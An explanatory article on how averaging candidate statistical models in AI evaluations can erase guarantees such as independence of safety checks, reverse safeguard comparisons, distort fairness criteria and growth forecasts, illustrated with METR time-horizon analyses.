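# Reporting AI evaluation results over a set of models so that what holds in every model is kept

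## What does averaging several models into one belief lose?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under conditions that an evaluator sets. The evaluator gives the system a collection of tasks, often several times each, and usually scores each attempt as a pass or a failure. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the resulting data as typically nested, with repeated attempts inside tasks, tasks inside benchmarks, and benchmarks inside domains such as coding or reasoning.

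A developer or a regulator wants to know how an AI system will do outside the test, and an evaluator can't infer that from a list of passes and failures without assumptions about how the scores came about. Even interpreting a plain percentage requires such assumptions. NIST's *New Report*, from the US standards agency, explains that one accuracy figure can estimate either how well the AI system does on the benchmark's particular questions or how well it would do on the wider population of questions like them. The second estimate is more uncertain because it treats the benchmark's questions as a sample, and two AI systems can differ significantly on the first measure without differing significantly on the second. NIST therefore wants evaluators to adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

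A candidate model is one such set of assumptions, precise enough to assign a probability to every outcome. It may be a statistical model (success falls with task length along a certain curve) or a model of the world (the AI system behaves in ordinary use as it does in tests). More than one model usually fits the data. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that, for one system, the choice among reasonable curves changed this estimate by a factor of about 1.5.

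The differences grow once the evaluator extrapolates. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on an internet forum, fitted four shapes of growth in ability over time to METR's data, and all four fit nearly equally well. If ability grows linearly, the 95% interval for when AI systems reach a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033. If it grows quadratically, the interval is July 2028 to March 2032. A commenter objected that data going back to 2019 would count against some of the shapes, but the four still fit about equally well when refitted to all the data.

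The collection of candidate models that a report covers is its model set. Which of them is true is one more unknown, and statisticians write it as a variable, the model indicator M: M = 1 if model 1 is true, M = 2 if model 2 is true, and so on. (This supposes that the set contains the true model, or at least a serviceable stand-in for it.)

### The standard treatment

The usual way to get one result out of a model set is Bayesian model averaging. For any outcome x,

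$$P(x) = \sum_m P(m \mid \text{data})\, P(x \mid m, \text{data})$$

Here P(x | m, data) is the probability of x under candidate model m after the evaluator has fitted that model to the data. P(m | data) is the weight on model m. The evaluator calculates it with Bayes' theorem, multiplying the probability they gave the model beforehand by the probability of the data under that model, then rescaling so that the weights sum to one. Averaging the models' distributions with these weights gives a single distribution, called the model average. It is a mixture, meaning a weighted average of distributions whose weights are non-negative and sum to one.

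Hinne, Gronau and colleagues (2020), in *A Conceptual Introduction to Bayesian Model Averaging*, explain model averaging with the example of a late train. The cause may be an accident (probability 0.15, a delay of hours), a hailstorm (0.25, perhaps half an hour) or a slow freight train ahead (0.60, hardly any delay). A passenger who plans only for the freight train, because it is the most likely cause, ignores a 40% chance of being wrong. Since only the delay matters to the passenger, it makes sense to average the delays under all three causes, weighting each by its probability.

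Model averaging is respected partly because nobody had to invent its rule for combining models. Steel (2017) points out in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* that the formula follows from the laws of probability once the identity of the model is treated as an unknown like any other. Keller and Kamary (2017), in *Bayesian model selection and averaging via mixture model estimation*, break it into two steps. The analyst first forms a joint distribution over the unknown quantities and the unknown model. The analyst then sums over the models, which removes the model from the result, and everything that averaging loses is lost in this second step.

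Averaging compares well with the practical alternative of picking the best-fitting model and treating it as true. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, the standard tutorial, warn that picking one model leads to over-confident inferences and to decisions riskier than they look. Steel gives an example from research on capital punishment, where only 20 models, all built from defensible choices, produced estimates from 63.6 lives lost per execution to 20.9 lives saved. An analyst who used just one of them could have reported that executions save lives or that they lead to more deaths. Averaging also gives the best predictions, judged by the evaluator's own probabilities, under common scoring rules such as squared error.

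Most of the method's known weak points concern the weights. Steel notes that the weights depend heavily on prior assumptions and that more data does not fix this. They can also favor one model far too strongly. According to *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023), when every candidate model is somewhat wrong, nearly all the weight tends to go to one of them, even if several predict about equally well, and a new sample of data can shift it to another. These are problems with getting the weights right, but the loss that matters here occurs even when the weights are perfect.

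### Two checks on an AI system

Suppose a developer runs two checks on an AI system before release, say an automated test suite and a human reviewer. A fault reaches users only if both checks miss it. The evaluator has two candidate models. In model 1, faults in real use resemble the ones the evaluator planted in trials, and each check misses a fault with probability 0.1. In model 2, real faults are harder to spot than planted ones, and each check misses a fault with probability 0.5. Both models give the same probability to the trial results, so an evaluator who gave the models equal weight before the trials still does afterward.

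Within each model, the test suite and the reviewer miss faults independently, so the probability that both miss a fault is the product of their miss rates. This is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in model 1 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in model 2. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 2013) uses the same numbers for two tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is 0.1 or 0.5.

| What happens to a fault | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model average | Product of averaged miss rates |
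|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks miss it | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Only the test suite misses it | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Only the reviewer misses it | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Neither misses it | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The model average gives a probability of 0.13 for a double miss. Each check alone has an average miss rate of 0.3, halfway between 0.1 and 0.5. If the checks were independent in the average, the probability of a double miss would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, not 0.13. The evaluator's overall belief therefore loses the independence that held in every model the evaluator considered possible.

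This happens because a miss is evidence about which model is true. The evaluator starts by giving model 2 a probability of 0.5. When the test suite misses a fault, that rises to 0.25 / 0.30, or about 0.83, because misses are five times as common in model 2. The reviewer's expected miss rate therefore rises too, from 0.30 to about 0.43. The two checks are correlated only because the evaluator doesn't know which model is true. This correlation accounts for the whole gap between 0.13 and 0.09, since each model's miss rate is 0.2 away from the mean of 0.3, and 0.2 squared is 0.04.

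For an evaluator who gives each model a probability of one half, 0.13 is the correct credence (degree of belief) that the next fault will get past both checks. An evaluator who first averages each check's miss rate over the models and then multiplies the two averages gets 0.09, almost a third too low. This calculation wrongly assumes that the checks are still independent after averaging. The mistake is easy to make because the checks are independent in every model, and a safety report that lists one averaged miss rate per check encourages readers to multiply them.

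An evaluator who sells insurance against a double miss at $9 for every $100 of cover expects, on the evaluator's own beliefs, to pay out $13 and so lose $4. At a price of $13, the evaluator expects to break even. Kyburg and Pittarelli attack averaged odds with an argument that seems at first to apply to 0.13 too. They grant that the averaged odds are coherent, so no combination of bets at those odds is sure to lose money. But they construct a pair of bets, each fair at the averaged odds, on which an opponent expects to gain −250p² + 150p − 12.50 dollars per round if the coin's true chance of heads is p. That is a profit for every p strictly between 0.1 and 0.5, with a peak of $10 at 0.3. Their bettor believes that the chance may lie anywhere in that range, and for such a bettor the objection has some force. But if the only candidates are two models, one at 0.1 and the other at 0.5, the argument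 doesn't count against 0.13, because the opponent's expected profit is zero at both values.

### What a faithful report keeps

A per-model guarantee is a claim that is true in every model in the set. In the example, "the two checks miss independently" and "a double miss has a probability of at most 0.25" are both per-model guarantees. They do not depend on the weights, which makes them valuable to readers who would have weighted the models differently.

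A report is faithful to a per-model guarantee if the reader can recover from it that the claim holds in every model, which requires the claim to hold throughout every model set that could have produced the same report. The model average fails this test for independence, as a second example shows. This example has a single candidate model in which half of all faults are easy and half are hard, and each check misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. The probabilities for the next fault are exactly those in the "Model average" column of the table. But in this model the checks are not independent. They tend to fail together because both are more likely to miss a hard fault.

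A developer would want to know which of these two situations applies, but can't tell from the averaged table. With two models and independent checks, a thousand real faults will produce about 10 double misses under one model and about 250 under the other. Once the developer has measured each check's miss rate in real use, multiplying the rates gives the right answer. In the single model with easy and hard faults, a thousand faults will produce about 130 double misses, but a developer who measures each check perfectly gets a miss rate of 0.3 for both, multiplies, and expects 90. Further measurement of the checks one at a time would never reveal the error.

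A claim that holds in every model can also hold in the average without the average being faithful. If every candidate model gives some failure a probability below 5%, so does the average. But a reader who sees an average of 4.5% cannot tell whether every model was below 5%, because the average could come from one model at 2% and another at 7%. Claims that always carry over to a mixture when they hold in every model are called convex properties. Independence is a non-convex property, because it can hold in several distributions and fail in their mixture.

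A defender of averaging can fairly reply that the loss comes from how the method is used and reported. Steel recommends it for quantities that are "not model-specific", meaning that they have the same interpretation in every model, and Hinne and colleagues say that it is less useful when the models themselves are the object of interest. When one model puts the answer near 0, the other puts it near 1, and the average falls near 0.5, they blame the decision to summarise two separate peaks by a single point. The same defence applies to the two checks. If the evaluator asks whether the checks are independent in the true model and averages the answers, the result is yes with probability 1, since the answer is yes in both models. Bayesian reasoning therefore preserves the guarantee, which is lost when evaluators publish only the averaged distribution over outcomes. That practice is common enough,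 and the defence doesn't help a reader who has only the published distribution.

Treating the candidate models as the opinions of different experts and looking for a better way to pool them doesn't solve the problem either. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) describes a desirable property called independence preservation, which requires that two events be independent in the consensus if they are independent for every expert. Weighted averaging lacks this property. Yet *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (2018) cites a theorem that makes averaging hard to give up. It shows that weighted averaging is the only method for which the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event and equals their common figure whenever they all agree.

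To keep the guarantee, an evaluator has to report something other than one pooled distribution over outcomes, and there are four main options. The first is a separate result for each candidate model. The second is a set of probability distributions (a credal set), an idea from imprecise probability that *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies to AI evaluation. The third is worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest values a result takes as the prior probabilities range over a whole class. The fourth is the joint distribution of the outcomes and the unknown model M, without summing over M.

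## Which evaluation claims survive averaging and which do not?

A claim about a probability distribution survives every averaging of models exactly when the set of distributions that satisfy it is convex. Cozman's *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* gives the usual definition, under which a set is convex if, whenever it contains two distributions P₁ and P₂, it also contains αP₁ + (1 − α)P₂ for every α between 0 and 1.

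To prove this, suppose first that the set isn't convex. Then some mixture of two of its members lies outside it. If an evaluator averages those two models with the weights of that mixture, the claim is true in both models but false in the average. Now suppose the set is convex. Then any average of two of its members lies inside it. An average of three is a mixture of the third with an average of the first two, so it also lies inside, and the same step extends to any number of models.

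A claim that passes the test survives averaging over any models with any weights. A claim that fails can still survive a particular average, as some do below, but a reader has to look at the models before relying on it.

### Claims that pass

Most claims that survive averaging are linear, meaning one can write them as inequalities between weighted sums of probabilities. Let $w_m$ be the weight on model $m$, $P_m$ the distribution under that model, and $\bar P$ their weighted average.

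- A bound on a probability passes. If $P_m(A) \le c$ in every model, then $\bar P(A) = \sum_m w_m P_m(A) \le \sum_m w_m c = c$.
- A bound on an expectation passes by the same line, with the expected value of a score in place of the probability of A.
- A bound on a conditional probability passes because P(A | B) ≤ c is equivalent to P(A and B) ≤ c P(B), which is linear.
- A limit on the divergence from one fixed reference distribution Q passes. If no event's probability differs from its probability under Q by more than d in any model, then $|\bar P(A) - Q(A)| \le \sum_m w_m |P_m(A) - Q(A)| \le d$ for every event A.

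Bounds on expected values cover much of what evaluators want to report. "AI system A has a higher expected score than AI system B" survives averaging because it is a bound on the expected difference between the two scores. "When a user asks for harmful help, the AI system complies at most 5% of the time" also survives, however much the models disagree about how often users ask.

The last case depends on the reference being fixed. Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another, also passes when the reference stays the same. But statisticians measure the dependence between two variables by the divergence of their joint distribution from the product of its marginals, and that product changes with the joint distribution. For the two checks on an AI system, this divergence is zero in each model and positive in the average.

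*HW1 solutions*, a set of worked answers to exercises in convex optimisation, applies the test to nine claims about a random quantity, and eight pass. The least obvious of the eight are bounds on a quartile. "The lower quartile is at least 60" amounts to a cap on the probability of results below 60, so it is linear after all. The same reasoning covers medians: if the median time between failures is at least 100 hours in every model, it is at least 100 hours in the average. (Only the bound carries over. The median of the average is generally not the average of the medians.)

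Claims joined by "and" pass if each part does, since the average then satisfies every part.

### Claims that fail

Averaging can make a claim with "or" in it false even when the claim holds in every model. Suppose an evaluator has good reason to think that an AI system either has or hasn't learned a way round some restriction, so that the risk of a breach is either below 5% or above 95%. The risk is 2% in one model and 98% in the other. With equal weights the average is 50%, which doesn't satisfy the claim.

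The only claim in *HW1 solutions* that does not survive averaging is a cap on variance. In the counterexample, a quantity is certainly 0 in one model and certainly 1 in the other. Its variance is zero in both models, which is under a cap of 1/5, but with equal weights the variance of the average is 1/4. This could happen with an AI system that gives the same result on every run when nobody yet knows which result. The variance of a model average is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means. The second term is never negative, so a floor on variance survives averaging but a cap may not.

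Averaging may also produce a distribution with more than one peak, even when every model's distribution has only one. For example, two models might give an AI system's five possible grades probabilities of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Each distribution has one peak, but their equal mixture, (0.05, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.05), has two.

Independence does not survive averaging either, as the two checks showed. In the standard example, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, two variables are independent in each of two models, and each variable equals 0 with probability 1/3 in one model and 2/3 in the other. Cozman calculates that both are 0 with probability 5/18 in the equal mixture, where independence would require 1/4.

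The size of the gap follows a simple formula. Suppose two events are independent in both of two models, with probabilities a₁ and b₁ in the first and a₂ and b₂ in the second, and the first model has weight w. Then

$$\bar P(A \text{ and } B) - \bar P(A)\,\bar P(B) = w(1-w)(a_1 - a_2)(b_1 - b_2)$$

In Jeffrey's example the gap is 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/36, the difference between 5/18 and 1/4. If both models have some weight, the gap is zero only when they give the same probability to at least one of the events. So an evaluator who knows the human reviewer's miss rate and is unsure only about the test suite's can multiply the averaged rates without error.

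Averaging can break conditional independence in the same way. Kyburg and Pittarelli give a table for three yes/no variables, which can be read as the two checks plus the type of fault. In both models, 40% of faults are type A and 60% are type B, and the checks miss faults independently within each type. In one model, the test suite misses 1/6 of type B faults and the reviewer misses 1/3. In the other, they miss 1/3 and 1/2. With equal weights, the average gives a probability of 0.0667 that a fault is type B and gets past both checks, but conditional independence would require 0.0625. For type A, the models disagree about the test suite's miss rate (1/2 against 1/4) but agree that the reviewer misses half, so independence survives averaging, as the formula implies.

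How much the loss of independence matters depends on why the two checks were independent. Kyburg and Pittarelli concede that if the independence is only a numerical accident, losing it is not a fault in the averaging. But if the evaluator has a reason to believe in it, for instance that the two checks use unrelated methods, averaging discards something the evaluator knew.

Switching to another kind of average helps only a little. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* compares two ways of pooling the probabilities of two experts who both hold that two events are independent. One expert gives the events probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the other gives 0.8 and 0.6. Ordinary averaging gives a probability of 0.365 that both events occur, but independence requires 0.3575. A weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, keeps the two events independent. But if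 a third event depends on both of them, the geometric mean generally loses their independence too. The paper cites a theorem that, with five or more possible outcomes, no pooling rule that meets one mild condition preserves every shared independence unless it copies one expert. Another drawback of the geometric mean is that it is not the distribution that the laws of probability give an evaluator who is unsure which model is true. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes that geometric pooling and averaging each succeed where the other fails.

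### A safeguard that seems to do harm

Averaging can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a developer ships an AI system with a safeguard that customers can turn on or off, and an evaluator has two equally weighted models of how customers use the system. In model 1, attacks are common and customers keep the safeguard on in 90% of cases. In model 2, attacks are rare and customers keep it on in 10% of cases.

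| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard is on | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Failure rate when it is on | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Failure rate when it is off | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

In both models failures are 10 percentage points rarer with the safeguard on. In the average they are 22 points more common.

The probability that the safeguard is on and the AI system fails is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in model 1 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in model 2, which average to 0.23. Dividing by the 0.50 probability that the safeguard is on gives the 0.46 in the last column. With the safeguard off, the joint probabilities are 0.06 and 0.18, which average to 0.12, and dividing by 0.50 gives the 0.24.

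This is Simpson's paradox, with candidate models in place of subpopulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) traces such reversals to weights that differ between the two sides of the comparison. Here, finding the safeguard on raises the probability of model 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, and finding it off lowers it to 0.1. The figure of 0.46 therefore comes mostly from the model in which failures are common whether the safeguard is on or off. Any bound on a single failure rate that holds in both models still holds after averaging. The comparison of two conditional probabilities fails the test because clearing the fractions leaves products of probabilities instead of sums.

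The encyclopedia gives two conditions, either of which rules out a reversal. The first is that customers use the safeguard equally often in every model. If they had it on half the time in both models, the averaged failure rates would be 0.30 with it and 0.40 without it, and the 10-point advantage would remain. The second is that, across all models, the highest failure rate with the safeguard is lower than the lowest rate without it. The example violates this condition too, since the highest rate with the safeguard is 0.50 and the lowest without it is 0.20.

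In the simulations that the encyclopedia cites, reversals occur in at most 3% of randomly drawn tables. This is only mildly reassuring, because an evaluator's models are not drawn at random. Dangerous conditions tend to bring both more failures and more use of safeguards, which is the kind of correlation that produces reversals.

A better remedy is to report the effect of turning the safeguard on. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, states that an action that makes an event more likely in every subpopulation makes it more likely overall, provided the action doesn't change the subpopulations' shares. Turning on a safeguard doesn't change which model is true, so the condition holds here. If each model's rates describe real effects of the safeguard, turning it on lowers the averaged risk from 0.40 to 0.30. A developer deciding whether to make the safeguard compulsory needs these two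 figures, while an insurer who learns that a customer already has it on should expect a failure rate of 0.46.

Pooling results over contexts can hide an effect just as pooling them over models can. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training an AI system to be fairer on one attribute makes it less fair on others. The pooled results showed no such spillover, but fairness deteriorated significantly in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status.

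### Constant growth that seems to accelerate

Forecasts of AI ability often assume exponential growth, such as in the length of task AI systems can complete. Suppose that length starts at one hour in two forecasting models and doubles at a constant pace, every 4 months in one and every 8 months in the other. If the two models have equal weight, the expected length is the average of the two curves.

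| Months from now | Fast model (hours) | Slow model (hours) | Average (hours) | Current doubling time of the average (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 24 | 64 | 8 | 36 | 4.2 |

Growth is steady in both models, but the averaged curve speeds up. A reader who sees only the average might think the forecaster expects progress to accelerate, perhaps because AI systems will take over AI research, even though neither model includes acceleration or that cause for it.

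The average accelerates because the faster curve makes up a growing share of it. At any moment, the average's growth rate is the mean of the two curves' growth rates, weighted by their current heights. At the start the curves are equally high, so the average grows at (1/4 + 1/8)/2 = 3/16 of a doubling per month, or one doubling in 5.3 months. Two years later the faster curve accounts for 64 of the 72 hours, so the rate is 8/9 × 1/4 + 1/9 × 1/8 = 17/72, or one doubling in 4.2 months. The doubling time keeps falling toward 4 months. The average accelerates whenever the candidate doubling times differ.

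Exponential curves fail the test because they do not form a convex set, but bounds on growth survive averaging. "The length doubles at least every 8 months" sets a minimum for the ratio of the curve's slope to its height. Multiplying by the height turns this into a linear inequality, as with a bound on a conditional probability.

A forecaster could keep the growth constant by averaging the growth rates instead of the curves. Dormann, Calabrese and colleagues (2018), in the supporting information to *Model averaging in ecology*, explain that the two procedures agree for linear models and differ for non-linear ones. They add that the difference is often small enough to ignore for common curves. It is too large to ignore here, because a constant rate of 3/16 doublings a month leads to about 23 hours after two years, against an expected value of 36. Averaging the doubling times, which sounds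 just as reasonable, gives 6 months and a forecast of 16 hours. Both methods keep the shape of the curve but don't give the expected length, which a planner would usually want from the average.

### Fairness criteria

Many fairness tests are claims of independence. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds, which requires a system's decision to be independent of a protected attribute, such as race, given the true outcome. For loan decisions, this means that applicants who would repay must have the same chance of approval in every group, and so must applicants who would default.

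Equalised odds survives averaging if the candidate models agree on who applies and differ only in how the AI system decides. This is because equalised odds is a linear constraint when the population is fixed, a property Hardt and colleagues use to find the best fair decision rule by linear programming. If the models disagree about the groups' shares among people with the same true outcome, the average can violate equalised odds even when every model satisfies it.

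Suppose that in model 1, group A makes up 90% of the applicants who would repay, and the AI system approves 90% of those applicants in each group. In model 2, group A makes up 10% of the applicants who would repay, and the system approves 50% of them in each group. The models have equal weight and the same number of applicants who would repay. After averaging, the approval rate among those applicants is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 for group A and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54 for group B. An auditor needs only the joint distribution of outcome, group and decision to compute equalised odds, so an auditor given the averaged table could calculate correctly and report a 32-point gap that exists in neither model.

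Researchers have studied this arithmetic in federated learning, where several organisations (clients) train one shared system without exchanging their data. Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, describe two lenders, one whose customers are 90% women and one whose customers are 90% men. The system approves everyone at the second lender and nobody at the first. Each lender treats men and women alike, but if the lenders are the same size, 90% of men get a loan and 10% of women do. They show that fairness at every client guarantees fairness overall if the protected attribute, here gender, is distributed in the same way across clients. According to *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023), unfairness at the clients and the difference between their data together put an upper bound on the overall unfairness, so the damage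 is limited when the clients' data are nearly alike.

The comparison is limited because both lenders exist, whereas only one candidate model is true. The pooled gap between men and women is between real people, but the 32-point gap reflects the evaluator's uncertainty about which model is true, so it would be a mistake to order a developer to fix it. Most methods for fair federated learning enforce fairness either in the pooled population or at each client, but not both. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does both, setting one limit on the equalised-odds gap for the whole population and a separate limit for each client. An evaluator can likewise report the gap in every model.

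### Claims that are true only of the average

The opposite error is to assume that a claim true of the average holds in at least one model. Kyburg and Pittarelli describe a die that its maker has biased in one of two ways. Either a 1 has probability 1/12 and a 2 has probability 3/12, or the reverse, and the other faces have probability 1/6 each. The equal-weight average of these two possibilities is a fair die, even though the die is known to be biased.

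Averaging can also make a discriminatory system look fair. In another of Hamman and Dutta's examples, the system approves only men at one lender and only women at the other. With men and women spread evenly across both, the overall approval rates are equal. If the two lenders are instead two candidate models of a single AI system, the averaged table passes the fairness check, but the system certainly discriminates, against women in one model and against men in the other. For a regulator this is worse than the false alarm over equalised odds, because nothing in the published figures would prompt further investigation.

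Applying the convexity test to a claim's negation shows whether the claim can be true of an average when it is false in every model. A claim that is false in every model stays false in every average exactly when the distributions that violate it form a convex set. Claims with a single threshold meet this condition. For example, if the averaged failure probability is at most 5%, it is at most 5% in at least one model. Claims that give a range can fail it. "The risk is between 40% and 60%" survives averaging when it is true in every model, but it is also true of the average of 2% and 98%.

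The table gives the results of both versions of the test for common evaluation claims. "Not always" means that some choice of models and weights gives a counterexample.

| Claim | If true in every model, is it true in the average? | If true in the average, is it true in at least one model? |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of failure is at most 5% | Yes | Yes |
| AI system A has a higher expected score than AI system B | Yes | Yes |
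| When users ask for harmful help, the AI system complies at most 5% of the time | Yes | Yes |
| The median time between failures is at least 100 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Turning the safeguard on makes failure less likely | Yes | Yes |
| The probability of failure is between 40% and 60% | Yes | Not always |
| The AI system's outputs stay within a set distance of a fixed reference | Yes | Not always |
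| The variance between runs is at least a given amount | Yes | Not always |
| The variance between runs is at most a given amount | Not always | Yes |
| The risk is either below 5% or above 95% | Not always | Yes |
| The distribution of scores has a single peak | Not always | Not always |
| Two checks miss faults independently | Not always | Not always |
| Two checks miss faults independently, given the type of fault | Not always | Not always |
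| The AI system satisfies equalised odds | Not always | Not always |
| Failures are rarer in cases where the safeguard is on | Not always | Not always |
| Ability grows exponentially at a constant rate | Not always | Not always |

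## What does a separate report for each model preserve?

The simplest alternative to a model average is a table with one row for each candidate model. Each row lists what the model assumes, how well it fits the evidence, what result it gives, and whether the claim at issue holds in it. For the two checks on an AI system, the whole report is two rows.

| Candidate model | Assumption | Fit to the trial results | Probability that both checks miss a fault | Do the checks miss faults independently? |
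|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real faults resemble planted ones | Same as model 2 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | Real faults are harder to spot | Same as model 1 | 0.25 | Yes |

If each row gives one model's full distribution over outcomes, the table preserves every property of those distributions, both convex ones, such as a bound on a probability, and non-convex ones, such as independence. The table doesn't mix the distributions, so a reader can check any claim about them row by row.

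Real tables give only a few numbers per row, so readers can check only the claims that can be worked out from those numbers. For example, a double-miss probability of 0.25 could come from two independent checks that each miss half of all faults, or from two checks that always miss the same quarter of faults. The evaluator therefore has to add a column for the claim or publish enough for readers to work it out. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, which let outsiders add several of the candidate models discussed below.

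Readers can use the table to calculate an average with whatever weights they choose. Someone who gives model 1 a probability of 0.8 can calculate a double-miss probability of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.058, compared with 0.13 under equal weights. This calculation needs the separate rows, which can't be recovered from an average. An evaluator who has a view about the weights can add them as another column. A reader who needs a single probability but has no idea how to weight the models can't get one from the table.

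### The curve behind METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is a good test of this kind of report, because many people have analysed the same data under different assumptions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% horizon, which is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI system works.

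To estimate it, METR runs each AI system several times on about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a logistic curve to the passes and failures. If a task takes a human time t, the curve gives the probability of success as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When t equals h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1, and about a tenth when β is 0.6.

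The curve has only two parameters, so, as METR acknowledges in a note on the measure's limits, it can't fit the top and bottom of the data separately. An AI system that improves on very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. The curve also predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, where AI systems still fail now and then. A few such failures make the fitted slope shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR showed the size of this effect by altering the data for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

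In March 2026 METR compared the logistic curve with 11 alternatives. Four keep the logistic shape: one gives all AI systems the same slope, one caps reliability at 99.5%, one combines that cap with correlation between attempts at the same task, and one fits the curve by least squares. Two use a Cauchy curve, which has much thicker tails, and fit it in different ways. One uses a Weibull curve from survival analysis, treating a failure as a death. The other four assume no formula and smooth the observed success rates in different ways.

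The reasonable methods gave estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. The estimates differed less for most other AI systems. Opus 4.6 was the strongest performer at the time, and few tasks were hard enough for it to fail, so the data only weakly constrained the far end of its curve.

METR also tested how well the curves predict. For each family of similar tasks, it fitted every curve without an AI system's results on that family, then predicted those results. The logistic curve with a shared slope had the lowest error on both measures, though the Weibull curve, one of the smoothers and most of the other logistic versions came close.

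The choice of curve is only one of the assumptions. METR's task lengths are noisy, and the longest are probably overestimates, so METR estimated what the horizons would be without the noise. It also repeated the analysis without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. The table gives the results for four of the curves. The uncorrected figures were calculated from METR's corrected ones and the percentage changes it lists.

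| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% horizon (hours) | 50% horizon (hours) | 50% horizon, corrected for noise | 50% horizon, corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.2 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, reliability capped | 1.3 | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 1.6 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Weibull | 1.1 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The claim that the 50% horizon is at least 8 hours holds for all four curves before the correction and for none of them after it. An evaluator who varied only the curve could have reported that it holds in every model. The claim that the horizon is at least 5 hours holds for all four curves both before and after the correction. The correction is uncertain, since METR couldn't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from nothing to 60%, and that is a reason to show both columns.

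METR found that results from different reasonable methods mostly fall within its published confidence intervals, which are very wide. It considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis, often a factor of 2 in either direction.

### Better models and a failed independence claim

A comparison can identify only the best of the models it includes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) compared a baseline, METR's shared-slope logistic, with two other models on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. One lets difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve that all the AI systems share. The other also gives each task its own difficulty, so tasks of the same length can differ in how hard they are. Both had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 measures used to test predictions. METR had tried flexible curves without success,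 and Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because it fitted a separate curve to each AI system.

Their curve is nearly flat for tasks that take a human between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals, which is an exception to METR's finding that reasonable methods give estimates inside them. But these are older and weaker AI systems, and most of the gain in predictive accuracy came from the same group.

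The basic logistic model treats repeated attempts at a task as independent once the task's length is known. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that, under this assumption, all of an AI system's attempts at a task should have the same outcome about 60% of the time, but the real figure is 83%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, six attempts would all succeed on only one task in 64.

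Whether attempts are independent matters to anyone who plans to let an AI system retry until it succeeds. A column headed "Are attempts independent, given task length?" would contain a yes for the basic logistic curve and a no for METR's version with correlated attempts. The reader would see that independence does not hold in every model, and the evidence favors the models where it fails.

### Forecasts from four shapes of growth

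*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the reanalysis that fitted four shapes of growth, uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing. Each AI system has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and the probability of success depends on the gap between them. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, plus a random part for each task. Ability follows one of the four shapes over time. If ability grows linearly, the horizon grows exponentially, doubling about every 4.3 months.

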